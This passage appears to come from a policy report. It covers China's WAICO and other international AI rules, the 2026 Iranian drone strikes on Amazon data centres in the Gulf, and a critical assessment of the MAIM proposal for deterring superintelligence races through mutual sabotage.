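International rules do not appear to have made Anthropic, OpenAI or Google change anything. WAICO's agreement is not known to be in force, and the UN's processes cannot bind anyone. The Shanghai statement says leading AI companies should develop their models prudently and equip them with guardrails, but it is a chair's statement and has no legal force.

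Chinese developers did not treat that passage as a constraint either. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which had weak safeguards, a week after the conference closed. Z.AI and Moonshot later took steps against the use of their models for hacking. Those steps are consistent with the statement, but the companies cited the dangers of the models, and nothing suggests that they acted because of the Shanghai conference.

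A treaty from the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, has come a little further. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and signatories include Canada, Japan and Israel. Magliveras wrote in August that no one had ratified it, but the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026. The convention would affect developers only through the national laws of the governments that join.

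The rules with a visible effect on companies have come from individual governments or the European Union. The American order of June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw its two best models, and China made Meta give up Manus. The European Union's AI Act covers any developer that wants to sell there. In each case the authority had power over something the company could not easily give up, such as its legal home, its staff or a rich market.

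WAICO could influence AI developers through its members' markets. If Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and a few others adopted the same purchasing rules, a developer that ignored them would lose customers in several large countries. The European Union shows that this can work, but it has courts and regulators that enforce its law in every member state, whereas WAICO has a Council that prefers consensus and a Secretariat that does not yet exist. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, so a shared rule would have to spread well beyond China, its sponsor, before it cost the company much. For the next few years, WAICO is more likely to affect which models poorer countries buy than how American companies build theirs.

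### What the other members want

Many governments have reasons to join WAICO that have little to do with China's rivalry with the United States. Blablová thinks it is attractive mainly because it might give its members AI capabilities they lack. China has also offered cooperation centres for regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and access to an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

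American policy has helped China's case. The order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models ended on 1 July 2026, 15 days before the signing. It gave every government a recent example of losing access without warning, and Blablová argues that such sudden changes can make China look like the steadier partner. The order cannot explain the organization's creation, because China had been preparing it for a year, and there is no direct evidence that the order led any particular member to join.

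Countries can join WAICO without choosing a side. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026. But Caster considers Serbia's membership a "wake-up call", because he believes WAICO exists to make China's state-centred model of the internet, which leaves little room for human rights law, seem normal. Blablová, on present evidence, sees WAICO mostly as a framework for projects that China was already running with individual countries. Her view fits the record better so far, since the firm promises are training places, cooperation centres and weather warnings. Caster is concerned about what happens after several years of such projects, when officials trained in China write their own countries' rules, and it is too early to judge that after four months of preparation.

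Shared rules might also make everyone safer, including the leading developers. The Shanghai statement calls for human control of AI, clear limits on what AI agents may decide, records of what they do, and joint work against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. American developers could accept most of these measures. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. Those models are already free to download, so American export controls do not address this danger, but WAICO could reduce it by encouraging stricter testing of the models its members use.

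That would require the Council to adopt a test and China to apply it to its own companies before they publish their weights. China says it will start a pilot programme for ethics review at home. Its partners have some influence because Chinese developers hope to win them as customers. They also have a reason to use it, since a hospital in Nairobi has more to fear from a cheap hacking model than a ministry in Beijing does. A dozen or so of them could block a weak standard at a full meeting, but even two thirds of the votes could not make Moonshot delay a release, because only the Chinese government has that power.

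## Threatening data centres: the 2026 strikes in the Gulf and the mutual-sabotage proposal

A state denied advanced computing power can also damage what others have. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud company. A drone also came down near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Iran was retaliating for the attack, not trying to stop an AI project. But a year earlier, three prominent Americans had argued that great powers would threaten one another's AI projects, and that these threats could keep the peace.

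### Six months offline

At first, Amazon said only that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the Emirates and started a fire, 404 Media reported. The fire department cut the power, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn it back on. On 2 March the company blamed drones and said the strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Amazon's statement did not name Iran, but Fortune (2026) and other news organisations did.

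Iran was also firing at targets across the Emirates, including airports, ports and residential areas, according to Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026), so a stray drone could have hit one data centre. Damage to three Amazon sites in two countries within two days is harder to explain as chance. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region. On 21 July its Revolutionary Guards claimed through state-linked media to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)). Even if the claim was true, the strike would have made little difference to customers, because the March damage had already put Amazon's Bahrain service out of use.

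Kahn (2026) reported that the March strikes interrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software. Government bodies also relied on the damaged sites, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

Amazon's backup arrangements did not prevent this. Cloud companies divide each region into separate groups of buildings so that customers can carry on in one if another fails. If each group were out of action one day in 100, and the failures were unrelated, two would be out together on only one day in 10,000. Drones that hit several buildings at once break the assumption that failures are unrelated. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) gives this as the reason the standard safeguards failed.

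At the end of April, Amazon said that neither region could support customers' applications and that it had suspended billing (Tech Newsday, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, 2026). In mid-September, it said it could not reactivate several of the sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers have permanently lost data.

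These were general cloud data centres, and there is no public evidence that a leading developer trained a model there. The US military, which runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work. The strikes are good evidence that data centres are fragile and that a state at war will attack them, but much weaker evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

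### The mutual-sabotage proposal

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang addressed that question in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

The argument for mutual sabotage starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. If only one state had it, that state could design new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to escape nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could not rely on promises that it would use this power peacefully, and would also have to worry that it might lose control of the system. They would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because every government can foresee this, none would dare to race for dominance.

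The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The mutual-sabotage proposal is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. Anthropic thinks something close to this is plausible as soon as early 2027.

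MAIM can keep the peace only if four things are true:

- A state can see how far a rival's project has got.
- It can stop the project, or delay it long enough to matter.
- The rival believes that it would really do so.
- The rival's response stays limited, so that sabotage does not turn into war.

### Can a rival see the project?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can see each other's AI progress clearly enough for the threat of sabotage to work as a deterrent. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 partly for that reason. A government could miss a breakthrough, or mistake a large order of chips for a dash to superintelligence and attack a harmless project.

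Even the number of chips is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's highest estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus is about four times its lowest, and satellite photographs do not show whether the chips are serving customers or helping to design the next model.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice. They add that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and they want governments to agree on transparency and inspections. Their point about races is fair, but under MAIM governments would act on what they see, so bad information would do more harm than if they left rivals' data centres alone.

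A spy who gets close enough to judge a rival model's progress may also be close enough to steal the model. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a government that favours MAIM might choose not to bring its AI companies up to security level 5, so that rivals could monitor their work. The companies' model weights would then remain exposed to theft by the most capable states.

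### Can a rival stop it?

The case for this premise is that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that give off too much heat to go underground easily. The 2026 strikes in the Gulf support it, since two direct hits and one near miss put Amazon's services in two countries out of action for more than half a year.

But Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions, and the rest of its business carried on. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI developers could likewise move their training elsewhere and rebuild what they lost. The United States is also much harder for its rivals to reach than the Emirates were for Iran. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's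 territory without using nuclear weapons.

How much an attack achieves also depends on how many companies it delays. If one leading developer lost six months, the others would keep going and the American lead over China would hardly change. Delaying all of them by six months would use up most or all of that lead, which Dan Wang puts at six to nine months, but it would require a far larger attack.

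### Would the rival believe the threat?

A RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), argues that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its AI project, because it loses the project whether it gives up or suffers sabotage.

Let V be the value to a state of winning the race, C the damage an attack would do to it, and p the chance that a rival attacks and succeeds. If giving up is worth nothing, racing is worth (1 − p)V − pC on average, so the state does better by racing whenever p is below V/(V + C). If winning is worth ten times the damage, the threat of attack deters the state only when p is above about 91%.

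A more destructive attack raises C, so a smaller chance of it would be enough to deter. But it also risks heavier retaliation, which makes the threat harder to believe. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China would have to weigh that risk before disabling an American project, even by cyberattack alone.

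Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without completely stopping a determined rival. The threat could push the rival towards less risky methods, or make it divert money from research to protection. The algebra leaves out these partial effects because it treats racing as all or nothing, but they may be the proposal's most realistic benefit.

Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. A developer that adds a little capability at a time never gives its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja think vague limits can still deter, noting that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said precisely what would provoke a nuclear response. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an attack on a power grid is a distinct act that a government can choose to avoid, while AI companies improve their models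 all the time for ordinary commercial reasons.

In his own later essay, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack and delay American AI development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. Raising each estimate by ten points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%, so the result depends heavily on guesses that nobody can check yet.

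### Would the response stay limited?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other's progress with near-paranoia and misreads it. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend a ladder of responses that both sides understand in advance, starting with mild disruption and leaving time to negotiate before anything worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of war, and that MAIM makes the race somewhat more orderly.

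*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that prefers deterrence to racing, accepts that deterrence could lead to military escalation. It also notes that if developers protected their projects very well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, the milder steps on the ladder would fail and only missiles could stop them. A frightened government would then have to choose between a military strike and doing nothing.

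The war was already under way when the strikes in the Gulf took place. They show that a state in open war may treat a data centre as another target, but not what a government at peace would do after losing one.

### Stay exposed or build defences

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that it looks like a drastic escalation. RAND's researchers recommend more protection. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing, concealing and defending their own so that an attack would gain little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to discourage attacks by making the AI industry more resilient, inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry.

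Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving as he expects, unevenly and through many small steps, so that no single moment would justify a strike. That would be less true if AI systems began to speed up their own development sharply. Leaders might also strike because they wrongly expected a sudden jump.

The Gulf strikes gave data centre owners a strong reason to protect their buildings. The Emirates is considering underground sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The mutual-sabotage proposal, MAIM, would need companies to leave some of their most expensive buildings exposed for the sake of stability, which would be very hard to explain to investors or insurers.

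### Does falling behind make a strike more likely?

A state losing the race has a reason to act early, because its position will be worse next year and its rival's defences may be better. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND considers preventive attack the path to war most closely connected to the race. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, which can compete in other ways.

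A state that is falling behind will therefore find an attack attractive only if it also believes it has no better way to catch up. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get there first, then copy their work and put it to use faster. Chinese companies have had some success with this approach, learning from American models and renting American chips. An attack would damage the source they learn from.

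China has less reason for restraint each time Washington closes one of these routes. Rhodium Group's widest forecast for the compute gap in 2030 is 17 to 1, and a government that far behind might fear it would never catch up. This is no reason for American companies to leave their models easy to steal, but strict controls carry their own risk, which is small today and could grow with the gap.

Nuclear weapons also reduce the pressure to strike. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection, argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a single attack, because the opponent can hide them, move them and use decoys. If he is right, Russia and North Korea could fall far behind in AI without becoming easy to invade. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so it has more to fear from a superior rival, but it is much less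 able to reach data centres in the United States than those across the Gulf.

Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence. Mueller stresses that their beliefs about AI matter more for war and peace than its actual capabilities. Exaggerated claims about superintelligence could therefore be dangerous in themselves. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) gives the MAIM proposal as an example of the hype about military AI.

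### What the leading developers have to consider

The most immediate risk to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is that a data centre abroad will be close to a war. The Emirates plans a data-centre complex with 5 gigawatts of power, and officials said that OpenAI would eventually take 20% of it. That share, 1 gigawatt, could run up to about 770,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, more than nine times Horinger's estimated capacity. By September, OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The strikes may not be the reason, but they have made it harder to persuade American companies to spend tens of billions of dollars in the Gulf.

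Data centres in the United States are an ocean away from most attackers, but the largest sites still concentrate a great deal of computing power in one place. Spreading a training run over several sites reduces what a single attack can destroy, though it also slows training because results have to travel further between chips.

Insurance probably won't cover the whole loss, since ordinary property policies usually exclude war. At the November rental price, 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips earn about US$3.1 billion in six months. If a site of that size had a 2% chance each year (an invented figure) of losing six months to an attack, the expected loss would be about US$62 million a year, not counting destroyed chips. A company might accept that in return for cheap power, but its customers could still permanently lose data, as some of Amazon's did.

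Secrecy gives a developer limited protection. It can hide what its chips are doing, but satellites can still see a large campus, and a nervous rival may assume the worst. Sarah Kreps, who wrote the opening paper in the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far rivals have got, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. But publishing detailed progress would also help a developer's competitors, including those in China.

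A company cannot shoot down drones or deter a foreign army, so it has to rely on governments. Amazon found that protection imperfect even in a country with modern air defences. A government that defends a data centre will probably also want a say in what runs there, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how quickly Washington can take a model off the market. Military work adds another risk, because it gives an enemy a stronger reason to attack the data centre. Banks and hospitals that use the same buildings would share that risk unless the company kept its military work elsewhere.
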